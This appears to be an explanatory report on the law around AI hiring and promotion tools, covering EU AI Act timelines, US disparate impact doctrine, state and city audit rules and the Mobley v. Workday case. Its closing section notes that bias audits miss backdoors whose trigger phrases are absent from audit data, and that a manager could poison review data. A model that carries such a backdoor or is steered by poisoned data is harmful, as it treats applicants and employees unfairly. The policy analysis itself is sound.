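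The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, further separates the Act's security requirements from its requirements on bias. A high-risk system can now satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by meeting certain conditions in another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, but this doesn't satisfy the duties on biased data.

### When the EU duties apply

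The high-risk duties do not yet apply to hiring and promotion systems. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cooley says the main reason was a delay in the technical standards that companies need to show compliance.

Systems already in use before the new date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the fictional firm launched its assistant in 2026 and then changed only its data, it might never have to comply. It is unclear whether yearly fine-tuning would count as a significant change.

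The same regulation makes it easier to look for skew. An employer can't compare ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to them, but EU law restricts the use of such data. Providers and deployers may now use it when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and must delete it once the bias is corrected. This permission doesn't oblige deployers to check for bias.

EU equality law already prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good justification.

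### Disparate impact and the four-fifths guideline

US federal law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, which is intentional discrimination, from *disparate impact*, in which a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. A disparate impact case under Title VII has three steps:

1. The employee shows that a particular practice causes the disparity.
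2. The employer has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the employee can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the same purpose and that the employer refuses to adopt.

For the first step, federal agencies use a rule of thumb adopted in 1978, under which they generally regard a selection ratio below four fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. The fictional firm's ratio of 0.69 is well below that threshold. To meet it, group B would need 80 recommendations for every 100 in group A, instead of 69.

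The guideline is not a legal limit. A low ratio may be due to chance when the numbers are small, and a ratio above 0.8 can still be evidence of discrimination if the gap is statistically and practically significant. The firm's gap is about 2.5 standard errors, and courts often treat a gap of two or three as significant. With a skew of 0.12 standard deviations instead of 0.2, the firm would pass the four-fifths test at the same cut-off, even though about 20 members of group B would still miss a recommendation.

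At the second step, the firm might argue that its assistant accurately predicts managers' ratings. This is a weak defence if the ratings are biased. Under the 1978 guidelines, employers should check supervisors' ratings for bias before using them to validate a selection method. Employees could respond with independent assessments of the same people's work and propose those assessments as the less discriminatory alternative.

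Employers have an incentive not to look for a skew, because the study that would help them find it could also help someone sue them. Employees face a problem too, because once missed projects have left group B with less experience, the firm will find it easier to defend its scores as job-related.

### Federal enforcement

The federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate impact cases. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give them low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, then told its staff to close pending disparate impact charges by the end of September 2025.

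*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites the EEOC's position that employers are responsible for bias in suppliers' tools, but that position comes from an enforcement plan that predates the change. An executive order can't repeal Title VII, so employees can still sue, though at their own expense and without the help of the agency's investigators.

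According to the order, disparate impact rules push employers to balance their workforces by race to avoid lawsuits. The worry is reasonable if an employer responds to a low ratio by adjusting the totals without checking its data. Supporters of the rules reply that without them, unintentional discrimination would have no remedy. Reviews that managers skewed in good faith are an example of such discrimination.

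### State and city rules

| Place | Main requirements | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Yearly independent bias audit, published results and notice to candidates | Enforced since July 2023 |
| California | State discrimination law covers automated systems, testing for bias can count as evidence, and employers keep records for four years | In force since October 2025 |
| Illinois | No use of AI that has a discriminatory effect, no postcodes (ZIP codes) as proxies, and notice to employees | In force since January 2026 |
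| Colorado | Notice, explanations and human review, replacing a broader 2024 act | Due to apply from January 2027 |

California also has privacy rules, due to apply from January 2027, that give people the right to be notified of automated decisions about their employment and, with exceptions, to opt out of them. Colorado has repeatedly changed the dates in its law, so employers there should check the current statute. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), a Connecticut law in force since 1 October this year stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

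Illinois law comes closest to addressing the proxy problem described earlier, but the only proxy it names is postcodes. An employer could still use a model that relies on career gaps or schools attended, and would break the law only if the result was discriminatory.

New York City's Local Law 144 covers tools that substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions. It requires employers to publish selection ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but does not set a minimum ratio that tools must meet.

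The method can also understate a gap between groups. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the sample's median. With the fictional firm's skew, 54% of group A and 46% of group B would score above it, a ratio of 0.85. The firm could publish that ratio while promoting people at a cut-off where the true ratio was 0.69.

Mills reports that penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but enforcement has been weak. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. City officials had found one case of non-compliance at the 32 companies they reviewed, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

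### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is the main US test of whether a supplier is liable for a biased hiring tool. Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023 after companies using the software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. According to Law and the Workplace (2025), he claimed that the tools reflect employers' biases and rely on "biased training data", which is an allegation of skew rather than poisoning.

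In 2024, after dismissing Mobley's first complaint, the court let an amended one proceed on a disparate impact theory (Holland & Knight, 2025). Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' *agent* if they had delegated the screening and rejection of candidates to its software.

In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed a collective action that applicants aged 40 and over could opt into. The ruling gave little indication of who was right. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, notes that the standard is low at this stage and that the court looks more closely once the parties have exchanged evidence.

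Two rulings this summer went mostly against Workday. In June, Lin held that California law could protect applicants in other states because Workday allegedly directed the conduct from its California headquarters. Sellers reports that Lin also allowed a claim that the software uses career gaps and similar signs as proxies for disability. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that they can't, so the ruling may be overturned on a later appeal.

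Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that in the latest filings, dated 10 November, Workday opposed new class claims over race, sex, age and disability. Workday also asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that employers switch on and configure the features themselves, and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the collective's members.

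Workday also argues that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence either way, because most applications fail at any employer. A useful test would compare rejection rates for similar applicants at employers with and without the feature.

Workday says its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". Even if that is true, job qualifications can still act as proxies for those traits.

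The hearing on both motions is on 9 March 2027. So far the case has established only that a supplier can face such a claim in this court. Lin has not decided whether the tools discriminated or whether Workday acted as the employers' agent. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually, but few would find that worth the cost.

### Who should be responsible

Suppliers rightly point out that they don't control how customers use their products. If the fictional firm had bought its assistant and fine-tuned it on skewed reviews, the supplier would never have seen them. Employers object that they are held responsible for the results of a supplier's model they can't inspect. Both complain that the rules differ from place to place.

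For workers, these objections are a reason to hold both the employer and the supplier responsible. A rejected applicant usually doesn't know whether a model scored them, let alone which company caused a bias. If the supplier blames the employer's data and the employer blames the supplier's model, the applicant may have no one to sue. The case for supplier liability is strongest when the fault is in the shared model, because no single employer has enough data to see it across all the supplier's customers. An employer is better placed to find a skew in its own reviews.

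### What the rules miss

A bias audit can't detect a backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear in the audit data. An applicant could start using a trigger phrase the day after a New York audit, and the published ratios would still be accurate for the year before the audit. The AI Act's cybersecurity duties cover planted backdoors, but a provider has to find a backdoor before it can respond to it.

New York's law also doesn't require audits to include figures for age or disability, although Bone and colleagues found that post-training made models less likely to choose older applicants. The auditor is allowed to leave out a racial or ethnic group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

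Combining data from several employers can hide a problem too. Suppose two employers of equal size use the same tool, and each selects 10% of group A. One selects 6% of group B and the other 12%. The combined ratio is 0.90, which looks fine, but at the first employer it is 0.60. New York lets an employer that has never used a tool rely on an audit of other employers' data. Such an audit would not show a skew in the employer's own reviews.

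Discrimination law also protects only certain groups. If a manager poisons the reviews of a rival's team, the team's members may lose promotions even though they share no protected characteristic. The firm would have a security failure and perhaps a disciplinary case, but the employees might have no discrimination claim.
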